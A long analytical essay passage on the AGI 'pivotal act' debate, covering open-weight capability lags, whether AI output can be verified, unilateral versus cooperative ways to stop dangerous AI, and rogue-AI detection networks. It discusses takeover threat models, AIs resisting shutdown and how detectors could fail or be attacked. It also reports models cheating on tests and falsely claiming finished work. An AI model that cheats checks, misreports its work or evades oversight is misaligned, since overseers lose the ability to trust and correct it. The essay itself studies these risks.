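The model also treats the deadline as a risk that grows with each year of delay, rather than a date after which it is too late. Under item 4's figures, humanity has an 89 percent chance of getting through the first year and a 70 percent chance of getting through both years. Suppose that one actor could perform a pivotal act after either one year or two. If the act would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone after one year, which is about the worst risk Yudkowsky says he would accept, spending another year on alignment makes sense only if it brings that risk below 37 percent. The spread of the technology therefore pushes even a careful actor to go ahead before its AI is ready.

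With larger values of p, the deadline is much sharper. At 50 percent, item 4's figures give a 3 percent chance of surviving two years. Yudkowsky's view is closer to this, since he expects almost any sufficiently powerful AI built with present methods to kill everybody. A reader who thinks alignment will be fairly easy would choose a p far below 5 percent and get a much longer deadline from the same spread.

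Two of the model's assumptions are weak. One is that p is the same for everybody and never changes. Newcomers may well be less careful than the leader. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on cybersecurity and biology tasks, but it refused none of the testers' dangerous requests. This is stronger evidence about misuse than about whether an AI would escape its developer's control. But p could fall if researchers learn how to align these systems and share the method.

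The other weak assumption is that the actors' failures are independent. If all six train their systems in much the same way, they probably share the same flaws, and either most of the systems are dangerous or most are not. In the extreme case, six actors are hardly riskier than one. A frightening accident at one company might also make the other five stop. Both possibilities make N less important than it is in the formula. Competition makes N more important, because an actor with five rivals has more reason to hurry than an actor with none.

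### How far behind the followers are

Most of the data on catching up is about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private, so the gap between open and closed models is a convenient stand-in for the gap between leaders and followers.

For each major open-weight release since 2024, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a common index. Several flagship releases were roughly two to six months behind on the day they came out. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

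Cybersecurity may be a more relevant measure, since one of Yudkowsky's examples of a lethal AI breaks into other people's computers. The lag there is longer, at 6–7 months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart 2026), its score of 160 fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March at 157 and GPT-5.5 from April at 162. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

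The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of AI models. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the open-weight models it tested in 2026 were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

By these measures, Yudkowsky's guess of two years looks too long. Epoch AI's general index of AI capability had Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place in October 2026, with Google three points behind. Epoch AI equates a gap of eight points with about four months, so Google was roughly six weeks behind. The makers of Kimi, Ergo and GLM were all within about seven months of the leader on one index or another. That puts five other developers within about seven months of a leader, less than a third of the two years in item 4.

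Faster spread matters less in the toy model than one might expect. If N goes from one to six in seven months and then stays there, the chance of surviving the first two years drops from 70 to 59 percent. After that, the total risk depends far more on how many actors are capable than on how quickly they became capable.

AI systems can also improve a lot in a few months. METR measures a system by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Suppose, for illustration, that time horizons double every 3.6 months. A follower four months behind the leader could then manage tasks a little under half as long, and one seven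 months behind could manage tasks about a quarter as long. An actor with the two-year lead that Yudkowsky imagined could manage tasks about a hundred times as long as its nearest follower could.

METR's estimates of the doubling time seem fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant. The time horizons were less certain, and one plausible kind of error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

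It is harder to say what a doubling means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI grows with the time a human needs to do it. Between two and thirty minutes, difficulty hardly grew. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A follower with half the leader's time horizon might be almost as capable as the leader or considerably weaker, depending on where they are on the scale.

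The open-weight lag has barely changed, although the gap might be expected to widen if the leaders' AI systems speed up their research. Epoch AI put the lag at three months on average in October 2025 and at four months in the first part of 2026, and by Raschka's measure it was three months in December. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. The followers have apparently sped up too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) even reports that the time horizons of open models are doubling faster than those of closed ones, every 3.9 months compared with 5.5.

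### From test scores to the power to destroy the world

None of these tests measures the ability to destroy the world, and nobody knows what score an AI with that ability would get. The lags show how quickly capabilities have spread so far, which is evidence about the next capability only if it spreads in a similar way. AISI says that its cybersecurity results don't carry over to other abilities. It also warned that its measured lag couldn't predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability it saw in two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. By October, GLM-5.3 was just below both on Epoch AI's index, so open models seem to have made up most of even that jump in about six months.

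One reason to think the real gap is larger than the scores suggest is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

Longer tasks also seem to favour the leaders. On AISI's short cybersecurity exercises, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. But taking over the world would presumably be a long task, and people would try to stop it, whereas AISI's simulated networks have no human defenders.

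The real world is also messier than a benchmark, and the investor Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), at an 80 percent success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from test scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, the first world-destroying AI is further away than the charts imply, but once it exists, the technology could still spread just as fast.

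The leading labs may be further ahead than outsiders can tell, because the comparisons use only released models. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. They can also run far more copies of a model, so a group that downloads a dangerous model but owns only a few chips can't use it on the scale its developer could.

Open weights create the opposite problem, because they can sharply increase the number of capable actors almost immediately. AISI points out that people can remove a downloaded model's safeguards and that the developer cannot recall the copies. In a controlled test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 used published security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. If an open-weight model reached the level of capability that worries Yudkowsky, N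 would be in the thousands. With a thousand independent actors and no defences, a p of 0.1 percent leaves a 37 percent chance of surviving a single year.

The biggest gap in the evidence is what followers would do if the leaders stopped. Item 4 is about powerful actors holding back, but every lag above comes from a period when the leaders kept going and sold access to their models. In such a period, followers can learn which approaches work, hire the leaders' former employees, and train their own models on the output of the leaders' models, which is called distillation. If followers depend heavily on the leaders, they would slow down too, and restraint would delay them far longer than a lag of three to seven months suggests. If they depend mostly on their own research and chips, they would reach the leaders' old position within months and continue past it.

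## Which technical difficulties depend on the size of the saving act

The spread of AI can end in ruin in two ways. In the first, a careless developer builds a powerful AI without paying much attention to its goals, and the AI kills everyone. Only the second involves a pivotal act. A careful developer foresees the danger and runs its own powerful AI to stop the careless developer, but that AI kills everyone.

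Bensinger separates the two stories in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. Premises 1a to 1c below are parts of his first premise, about AIs that want to kill humans, and premise 2d is part of his second, about giving an AI the right goals.

- 1a: By default, an AI that can do science as well as people will act as if it has goals, choosing outputs that steer the world towards particular states.
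- 1b: Most goals give such an AI a reason to kill all humans if it finds a cheap and reliable way, because humans could threaten it and use resources that it could put to other ends.
- 1c: It is very hard to get rid of this tendency in an AI powerful enough to perform a pivotal act.
- 2d: It is very hard to make such an AI want to carry out, safely, a task that its operators chose and that helps stop other AIs from destroying the world.

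Premises 1a and 1b are about the least informed and least cautious developers in the world. Bensinger calls 1c a much stronger claim, because it says that the most cautious developers will fail too. But 1c applies to cautious developers only if they build an AI capable of a pivotal act or something similarly ambitious. In principle, they could stay well below that level. Bensinger and Yudkowsky argue that in practice they can't, because the careless developers would carry on and somebody has to stop them with a pivotal act.

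Showing that nobody needs a pivotal act gives careful developers a reason to stick to weaker systems, but it doesn't remove the danger from careless ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that careless developers have an 80 percent chance of destroying the world if nobody stops them, and that a pivotal act would certainly stop them but has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. Humanity then has a 50 percent chance of surviving with the act and a 20 percent chance without it. Showing that the act is a bad idea doesn't raise the 20 percent, though a treaty might. If the treaty couldn't kill anyone itself, it would need only a 37.5 percent chance of stopping the careless developers to be as good as the pivotal act, because humanity would still have a 20 percent chance of surviving if the treaty failed.

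In one respect, the pivotal act makes alignment easier. Bensinger thinks it is practically impossible to give one of the first AGIs all of humanity's core values, so he would have it do one protective task first, then take as long as necessary over the rest. He even thinks an AI is more likely to be safe if it doesn't represent humans internally at all. That might be possible for an AI that designs nanomachines, but hardly for one that negotiates treaties or manages a company. Replacing the one huge task with a lot of ordinary work would allow the use of less powerful AIs, but they would have to understand people and behave well in many more situations.

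Many technical items on the list apply to any developer of powerful AI, whatever it wants the AI for. For example, Yudkowsky says that people have to train an AI in safe conditions and then rely on it in dangerous ones (item 10), that training an AI on a goal doesn't make it adopt that goal (item 16), and that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist shutdown (item 23). In items 7, 9, 11, 26 and 30, he instead measures the difficulty against what it would take to stop every rival.

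### Finding out that an AI is hostile

Item 26 depends least on the pivotal act. Yudkowsky imagines that people learn to read an AI's plans from its internal workings while it is still too weak to kill them. In his scenario, DeepMind discovers that its AI is planning to kill everyone and refuses to run it, but Facebook AI Research destroys the world two years later. He adds that knowing a medium-strength system is hostile doesn't tell anyone how to build a strong one that isn't.

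Almost all of item 26 remains if the pivotal act is removed. The remaining claim is that a developer who discovers that its own AI is hostile has neither stopped its rivals nor learned how to build a better one. The part about building a better one would be true even if there were only one laboratory. The part about rivals assumes that they would keep going, as item 4 predicts, but doesn't depend on how anyone would stop them. It would no longer hold if the discovery itself made them stop, for instance because DeepMind published the evidence and governments believed it.

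In item 9, Yudkowsky says that the builders of a safe AI would have to run a system capable of killing everybody and rely on its design to prevent that. He compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the properties that keep it stable. If no pivotal act is needed, the comparison still holds for any AI that powerful, but the builders don't have to run one. They might run one anyway, because a company can make a lot of money with it.

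Bensinger thinks the easiest pivotal acts are somewhat harder than the easiest ways for a misaligned AI to seize power. If he is right, any AI that can save the world by itself can also take it over. Giving the AI a smaller task would then be safe only if the task is small enough that an AI able to do it still couldn't seize power.

### Checking what an AI proposes

In item 30, Yudkowsky argues that no output of an AGI is both checkable by humans and able to save the world safely once they have checked it. This would rule out having a powerful AI propose a plan for a pivotal act and carrying it out only if people find it harmless. If people need an AI to come up with the plan, the AI must know things about the world that they don't, so they can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do. If they can fully foresee the effects of an AI's plans, he says, the AI is much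 weaker than they are in that domain.

People can't foresee all the consequences of a plan made by an AI that understands the subject much better than they do, whether the plan is a business strategy or a pivotal act such as burning GPUs. But this doesn't make checking useless if AIs help through thousands of smaller contributions instead of one pivotal act. People can then accept the contributions they are able to check and reject the others, though they might have to reject some of the best.

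Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), rejects item 30 more directly. He thinks practical experience in research and development shows that "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain", and that people could check contributions to alignment research too. He adds that this isn't part of his central hope for alignment, so he could be wrong about it without giving up his overall view.

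A major example in his favor appeared in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof came out of months of expert-guided work with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Alpöge published it only as code in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof, because versions in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

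Nobody could have refereed the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by hand, but one independent checking program accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

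This doesn't refute item 30, which covers only outputs that could save the world. But in mathematics, at least, people can trust AI output they couldn't have produced and don't yet understand.

It worked because people had to understand very little of the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities used programs to confirm that the 17 million lines of code compile, that they prove the intended formal statement, and that the logic is valid. Some of the checks also ran on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere. Experts had to check that the short formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before there was a proof.

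To prove that a plan for ending the danger from AI is safe, someone would have to write down, in a formal language, what it means for the world to be safe afterwards, including everything the AI must not do on the way. Even a small physical task is hard to specify like this. Bensinger says that a pivotal act would take roughly the abilities needed to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the cellular level. A theorem that a machine will complete the strawberry task without destroying the world would have to include most of what people want from alignment. The theorem would also be about a model of the world, so the proof would be worthless wherever the model left out something important.

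The forum post *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem could save the world, finding it would immediately become the obvious line of research. He thought a superhuman theorem prover that doesn't pursue goals of its own might be much easier to build than a general AI, but he knew of no theorem whose proof could save the world.

In an unfinished draft that Bensinger cites, Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a dialogue. Alice keeps adding restrictions to an AI to make it safe, until it can output only proofs of theorems chosen in advance. The proofs go into a checker that prints a 0 or a 1, and then somebody destroys it with thermite. Bob agrees that this might work, but says the AI is now useless. Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how that would save the world. An AI has now proved the Riemann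 hypothesis, and Bob's question still applies.

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes using a theorem-proving AI to make a very large amount of money, spending it on an intelligence agency that looks for dangerous AI research, and then building support for an international ban. A commenter rightly objected that these are two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it. People could check every proof, but the plan's success would depend on the agency and the ban, which no program can check.

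### Why alignment research is harder to check than mathematics

Alignment research is harder to check than a theorem but easier to check than a plan to save the world. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a popular proposal in which each generation of AIs helps researchers establish that the next is safe. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree. Writing the code for an experiment is a crisp task, but deciding what the result implies about a more powerful AI is a fuzzy one, and people may make systematic mistakes about it.

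They argue that the research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of the AIs is trying to deceive anyone. Researchers can't put a possibly hostile AI in a position to kill people and see what it does, so they have to measure something else and judge how relevant it is. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaws. For example, if ten independent tests each have a 50 percent chance of missing a hostile AI, such an AI passes all ten about once in a thousand times. If the tests all rest on one mistaken assumption, it could pass all ten half the time. Researchers who treated the tests as independent would then underestimate the chance of a hostile AI passing all ten by a factor of about 500, even if they were right about how accurate each test was.

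Training on human approval makes this worse, because the mistakes that remain are the ones human reviewers are least likely to notice. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29 percent of samples. Researchers can still catch many errors of this kind fairly easily. On crisp tasks, they at least know what to look for, though checking can still be slow without a formal proof. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026), which is about AI agents that design algorithms, reports that using several AI reviewers caught many bugs but couldn't guarantee correctness, and calls verification "the central bottleneck".

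So Christiano's claim is right about mathematics but doubtful about the judgements that matter most for safety. His appeal to practical experience also has a problem, because in most kinds of research and development people verify things by trying them. They give a drug to a few patients, or run a new engine on a test stand, and fix whatever goes wrong. Item 30 is about checking a plan before anyone has tried it, which is much harder.

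Smaller acts allow some of the trial and error that makes verification easy. A hospital can test an AI's security patch on a single machine, and a government can try a new inspection scheme on one data centre, whereas nobody can try out a worldwide attack on GPUs in one city first. But this works only if the AI that proposed the measure isn't hostile and waiting for a better opportunity.

### Tasks that nobody can rehearse

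Item 11 concerns how much practice an AI can get. Developers can let an AI play Go millions of times because each game costs almost nothing to run. They can't let it fail to build nanotechnology a million times, so an AI that succeeds must carry over its abilities from tasks that are much cheaper to run, and its good behaviour must carry over just as far. Yudkowsky says no pivotal act is weak enough to avoid this problem, and that developers wouldn't get a thousand failed tries at burning all the GPUs, if only because people would notice.

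Without a pivotal act, AIs will still have to behave well in many situations that are too expensive or too dangerous to practise, including wars and financial crises. But how far an AI has to go beyond its training then depends on the job. For writing software, it may not be far at all. Yudkowsky needs the pivotal act to argue that somebody must attempt a job where that distance is enormous.

Christiano thinks item 11 misdescribes how AIs will do big projects. He expects developers to train them on smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine these abilities in large collaborations. These would involve many humans at first and become more automated over time. One AI might search the literature, another design a component and a third look for faults in the design, each having practiced its task thousands of times. He also sees no reason for a sudden leap from low to high intelligence,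 because developers can keep training the AI as it gradually improves.

The Riemann proof looks a bit like this. An expert guided the work over months, and Sutherland counted 175,187 modules of code, all of which compiled. But big results don't always need such a long collaboration. Torres also mentions 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. Mathematics suits both methods unusually well, because an AI can get immediate feedback on a proof and a failed attempt hurts nobody.

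With less reliable feedback, small errors accumulate. If each step of a project independently has a 0.1 percent chance of containing a serious flaw that nobody catches, a 1,000-step project has only a 37 percent chance of containing none. Engineers can often tolerate this because they discover the flaws when they put the parts together, but in a project that gets only one try, they would discover them too late.

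Dividing the work among several AIs may not make it safer either. Bensinger argues that a goal can emerge from AIs working together even if none of them has it individually. Having people pass messages between the AIs may not prevent this, since those people may not understand what the messages will lead to. Christiano has a good answer to the claim that an AI must go straight from toy problems to nanotechnology, but he still needs a way to tell whether the whole collaboration is safe, and thousands of practice runs on the parts don't provide one.

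### Whether weak systems can do enough

Item 7, the claim that no pivotal weak act exists, depends most on the assumption that a pivotal act is needed. Without that assumption, the claim is only that one AI too weak to be dangerous can't stop every other AI project by itself. That is very plausible, but it leaves open whether many such AIs, doing different things, could do enough together.

Christiano expects AIs to generate ideas, find problems with them and suggest improvements well before any AI is catastrophically dangerous. He thinks that by the time AIs can double the pace of AI research in general, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He concedes that this doesn't make the problem go away, since AIs may also fail to solve alignment. Yudkowsky replies to such proposals that alignment research is itself dangerously powerful work, however the AI does it.

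Events since then have partly supported Christiano, since AIs have clearly become very useful before becoming lethal. A speaker in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021) said that really good theorem proving would be "a hair's breadth" from full AGI. Claude, a general-purpose AI, has now helped prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics, and it has not tried to take over the world. But this doesn't show whether Claude is harmless because it is still too weak or because Anthropic trained it well, and only the first would make it passively safe in Yudkowsky's sense. Claude's usefulness also hasn't ended the danger from other AIs.

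Bensinger grants that a large amount of human-level thinking could be enough. In a comment on his post, he says that nanotechnology probably doesn't require superhuman thinking, and that people just lack the time. He thinks a thousand copies of the top researchers, run at a thousand times normal speed, could easily pause AI progress indefinitely. He is talking about copies of human minds, whose goals we have some reason to trust, but the same amount of work by AIs that are individually no smarter than a person should be about as effective.

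It should also be about as dangerous, because a workforce that can stop every AI project on Earth can probably do a lot of harm in other ways. The best argument for item 7 is therefore that the danger comes from the total amount of capable work, however many AIs share it. But people can inspect and interrupt a thousand separate projects in a way that they can't with one secret plan, and a hostile workforce would have to coordinate without anyone noticing. I think this weakens item 7 but doesn't remove it.

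A commenter on LessWrong argued that the debate about pivotal acts obscures the more basic question of whether aligned AI can stay competitive. The commenter wanted AIs that run factories, write software, manage armies and help enforce agreements about as well as unaligned AIs would. If most people used such AIs, they could expect to hold their own against a smaller group that used unaligned ones. Yudkowsky doubts that AI can be aligned with so little loss of competitiveness, and the commenter thought he should argue for that directly instead of speculating about nanotechnology.

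Competitive alignment would remove the need to trust one AI with one enormous task, but alignment would have to add little time or expense to every new generation of AI. Open-weight developers have recently been about three to seven months behind the leaders. If making each new model safe took eight months longer than making an unsafe one, developers who skipped the work would overtake the careful ones.

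Another commenter replied that even perfectly competitive alignment wouldn't be enough if attacking is easier than defending, because people with aligned AIs would have to perform a pivotal act immediately or die. A third commenter traced the disagreement to the speed of AI progress. If a single AI can go from ordinary to overwhelming ability in a few days, it matters little whether aligned AIs could compete with it the week before, and somebody has to prevent that AI from existing. If progress is gradual, the aligned AIs have time to respond, and no single task has to be nearly as large as burning all the GPUs.

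## Whether one actor must do it, or many can

Critch's two posts of 2022 address the claims that Yudkowsky defends least, namely that one event has to end the danger and that one actor has to bring it about. Critch thinks AGI could cause human extinction, and he agrees with item 7 that no AI is both harmlessly weak and strong enough to stop every other project. But he sees this as a reason why no single group should try to stop the others.

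### From "somebody must stop them" to "we must stop them"

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch takes apart an argument that he says he had heard from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction if its makers don't align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects carry on, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everybody.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to create weapons that destroy the other projects' hardware.

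He accepts the first premise, and he accepts the second with "the group lets" changed to "the world lets". Most of his case rests on this change. If the whole world is letting the other projects continue, then other people can stop them, and the group with the AGI is only one of many that could help.

Critch also describes how this might happen. Before a company has AGI, it will probably have developed other abilities that surprise people. It can show them to influential outsiders who had thought such abilities impossible or harmless, and who can then help bring in regulation. The company supplies evidence and advice but doesn't have to enforce anything.

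He is right that the conclusion doesn't follow, but a defender can repair the argument by adding the premise that nobody else will act in time. One reader thought that most people who favour a pivotal act believe this premise. The reader wrote that telling them it is a job for the United Nations does no good if they can't make the United Nations care.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware, such as electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics, in case an AGI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. But he objects to AGI companies planning to do it.

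### What the intention does before anyone acts

Critch expects much of the harm to come years before the act, and to come even if nobody ever performs it. A company that plans to shut down all its rivals has to hire people who accept that plan. They will find it hard to work with outsiders in good faith, and as the company grows they will start to suspect each other of disloyalty. If they get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before somebody stops them. Employees also change jobs, so rivals will hear about the plan. The rivals will fear for their influence over the future and even for their physical safety, and will take more risks to build powerful AI first.

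In his second post, Critch adds that a chief executive could worry that developers willing to break into other companies for the greater good might one day leave with an AGI on a thumb drive and use it against their own employer.

The toy model of accumulating risk shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose fear of an attack makes every actor hurry, and this doubles each one's yearly chance of releasing a world-destroying AI from 5 to 10 percent. Humanity's chance of surviving the first two years then falls from 70 to 50 percent, before anyone has attempted a pivotal act. The doubling is a guess, and Critch gives no estimate.

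John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that Critch had listed the drawbacks of one plan without comparing it with the alternative. He thought that aiming for a unilateral act raises the chance of carrying out a pivotal act by multiple orders of magnitude, even after allowing for how other people react. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act separately from the years of preparation before it.

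Wentworth's claim can be true only if governments acting together have at most a 1 percent chance of success, because two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100 and no plan has more than a 100 percent chance. If the unilateral plan has a 20 percent chance, governments can have at most 0.2 percent. Anyone who gives governments even a 5 percent chance has to reject the claim, whatever they think of the unilateral plan.

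Christiano also rejects the pivotal act, but he is not optimistic about governments. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that in 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to a challenge like this, and that the response to COVID lowered his confidence. He expects an agreement not to build powerful AI to be difficult, because countries have often failed to coordinate even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. Still, he gives such an agreement a much better chance of succeeding than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving. He says that preferring the pivotal act would require extreme confidence about the details of politics, and that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to know politics especially well.

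### How states would respond to a laboratory

In many of Yudkowsky's examples, a laboratory gains overwhelming power and uses it for something limited, such as keeping powerful computers away from other people. Christiano points out that the same power would let the laboratory impose any world order it liked. States would see this as a threat to their existence, and he thinks they would be right. He also thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret, and how strongly governments would react.

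A commenter on Critch's first post asked what the laboratory is supposed to do once it has melted the GPUs, since every government would treat it as an enemy and the chip makers would rebuild their factories. The laboratory would therefore need an AI that could defeat all the world's armies, and would then have to govern the world itself or persuade governments to go along with it. The commenter doubted that such an AI would be much easier to build safely than one with all of humanity's values.

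Another participant suggested nanomachines that destroy GPUs indefinitely and do little else, or AI-written propaganda that might not anger governments. The commenter expected people to design chips that the nanomachines wouldn't recognise as GPUs. If the commenter is right, the pivotal act loses one of its main attractions, that a single engineering task might not require an AI that understands people.

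The time needed to build hardware is also a practical difficulty. Someone who had built hardware wrote in the same discussion that thinking of a solution had probably been less than 1 percent of the work on every system they had helped to make. Most of the rest was building it, finding out why it failed and trying again. Standard electronic components alone took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive in normal times, and some took over a year during the chip shortage. A laboratory three to seven months ahead might get through one or two rounds of hardware before others caught up. During that time, its suppliers, contractors and employees could tell people what it was doing.

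The same person mentioned Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. A pivotal act has to reach every dangerous project, but Stuxnet destroyed only perhaps 10 percent of the centrifuges, even though its makers, probably two states working together, knew exactly which machines they were attacking.

Yudkowsky could reply that a superintelligence would find a faster route, such as self-replicating nanomachines that need no factory. That would avoid the delay, but it would require an AI far more capable than any that people know how to align.

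### Whether good intentions are enough

In October 2022, Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, addressed a question people often asked him, whether a small part of humanity should have so much control over the future. He answered that a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but that none exists, so the job falls to whoever is in a position to do it. He also expected a committee to do it badly.

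He nevertheless thought it morally essential that the small group not decide how the future goes. In his view, it should end the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral progress. He thinks it would be as tragic for any modern society, including his own, to fix its morals permanently as it would have been for the Romans.

Soares was fairly hopeful about this part, provided humanity survived to reach it, which he considered unlikely. Once nobody could destroy the world, people could take as long as they needed. He thought that a group competent enough to align an AGI would probably also see why it should give up its power, and that the serious alignment researchers he knew were already trying to work out how to do so.

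This is a reasonable answer to someone who asks what a well-meaning group should do, but it doesn't help much with Christiano's objection, which is about what everybody else would do. A foreign government can't check whether a laboratory's staff will hand back control of the world, and nobody will be able to force the staff to do so if they change their minds after the act. The government therefore has to respond to what the laboratory could do. Also, Soares's evidence is about alignment researchers, who may not be in charge when a company or an army has the first such AI.

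### The gain-of-function test

Yudkowsky thought the shared emergency shutdown Critch hoped for was obviously impossible in real life. He told Critch to go and do it, and promised to change how he talked about pivotal acts if it worked. He suggested that Critch first try the much easier exercise of getting a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly in order to study them.

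Wentworth used the same example against Critch's proposed route from demonstrations to regulation. Scientists had already shown how frightening gain-of-function research could be, and plenty of people had ideas for regulating it, but the world had not banned it. Everyone knows what a plague looks like, whereas the worst problems with AI are hard to notice. People can also make far less money from dangerous viruses than from AI.

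Critch's defenders had two answers. One was that the National Institutes of Health, an old and powerful agency that doesn't like listening to outsiders, oversees this field in the United States, whereas officials dealing with AI were still asking experts what to do. The other was that governments may care more about a technology that could overthrow them than about one that mainly threatens individuals. Someone objected that COVID had put great strain on governments too.

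American policy has since moved towards a ban. According to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, President Trump was ready to ban the research after winning his second term, and the virologists who had defended it were completely sidelined. In May 2025, he signed an order suspending federal funding for the most dangerous experiments until officials wrote a new policy.

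So a determined government can overrule a scientific field quickly. But this decision only covered funding in one country, and it followed a pandemic that had killed millions and that many Americans blamed on a laboratory. Yudkowsky was asking for something that would work everywhere, before the disaster.

### What an AI immune system would have to do

Critch's second post sets out his alternative, a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each do part of the work and no single institution imposes the result. For his "AI immune system", some might design the pulse emitters while others install them in their own territory. If one institution forced the whole system on the world, it would be a pivotal act.

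Critch thinks the process would be safer because the world would change bit by bit, and easier because nobody would keep alarming everyone else with plans to transform the world alone. He doesn't predict that it will succeed. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the immune system would be enough to make humanity safe, since his subject is how people might bring such an outcome about.

Yudkowsky didn't accept that assumption. He questioned how anyone would run such a network, called its operators a global dictatorship, and asked what violence they would use against countries that refused to take part. He asked whether they would send AI drones to kill political leaders who opposed the plan, who would control the drones, and how sure anyone could be that this government would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans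 are. A vague plan can easily sound less frightening, he wrote, and nobody can tell whether Critch's is gentler until he makes it more specific.

His questions apply equally whether one company or forty governments build the system. If a dangerous AI could run in any large data centre, then however many builders there are, somebody has to be able to inspect every such data centre and shut one down against its owner's wishes.

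Another reader, an engineer who writes as anonymousaisafety, doubted that a non-nuclear pulse emitter could be much gentler than a missile with a small warhead. A network based in the United States would have to fire into another country if the suspected AI were in China or Russia. The engineer thought such a network could be fairly secure against hackers. Many separate computers would watch internet traffic, and they could send only fixed-format alerts to a central machine with no outside connection. A human would review every alert.

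Even so, the network would be useless without a reliable way to recognise a rogue AI, and the engineer wasn't convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" meant anything definite. Another commenter saw four possibilities, all of them bad:

- An imprecise detector that acts quickly will shut down practically every computer.
- An imprecise detector that acts reluctantly will miss a rogue AI.
- A precise detector that nobody updates has to work for ever on AIs that its designers never saw.
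- A precise detector that people keep updating gives a rogue AI a target, because it can attack the people who write the updates.

The scale makes the first problem worse. Suppose the network checks 100 million computers once a day and flags a harmless computer once in every billion checks. It will raise about 36 false alarms a year, and acting on any of them could mean destroying part of someone's data centre.

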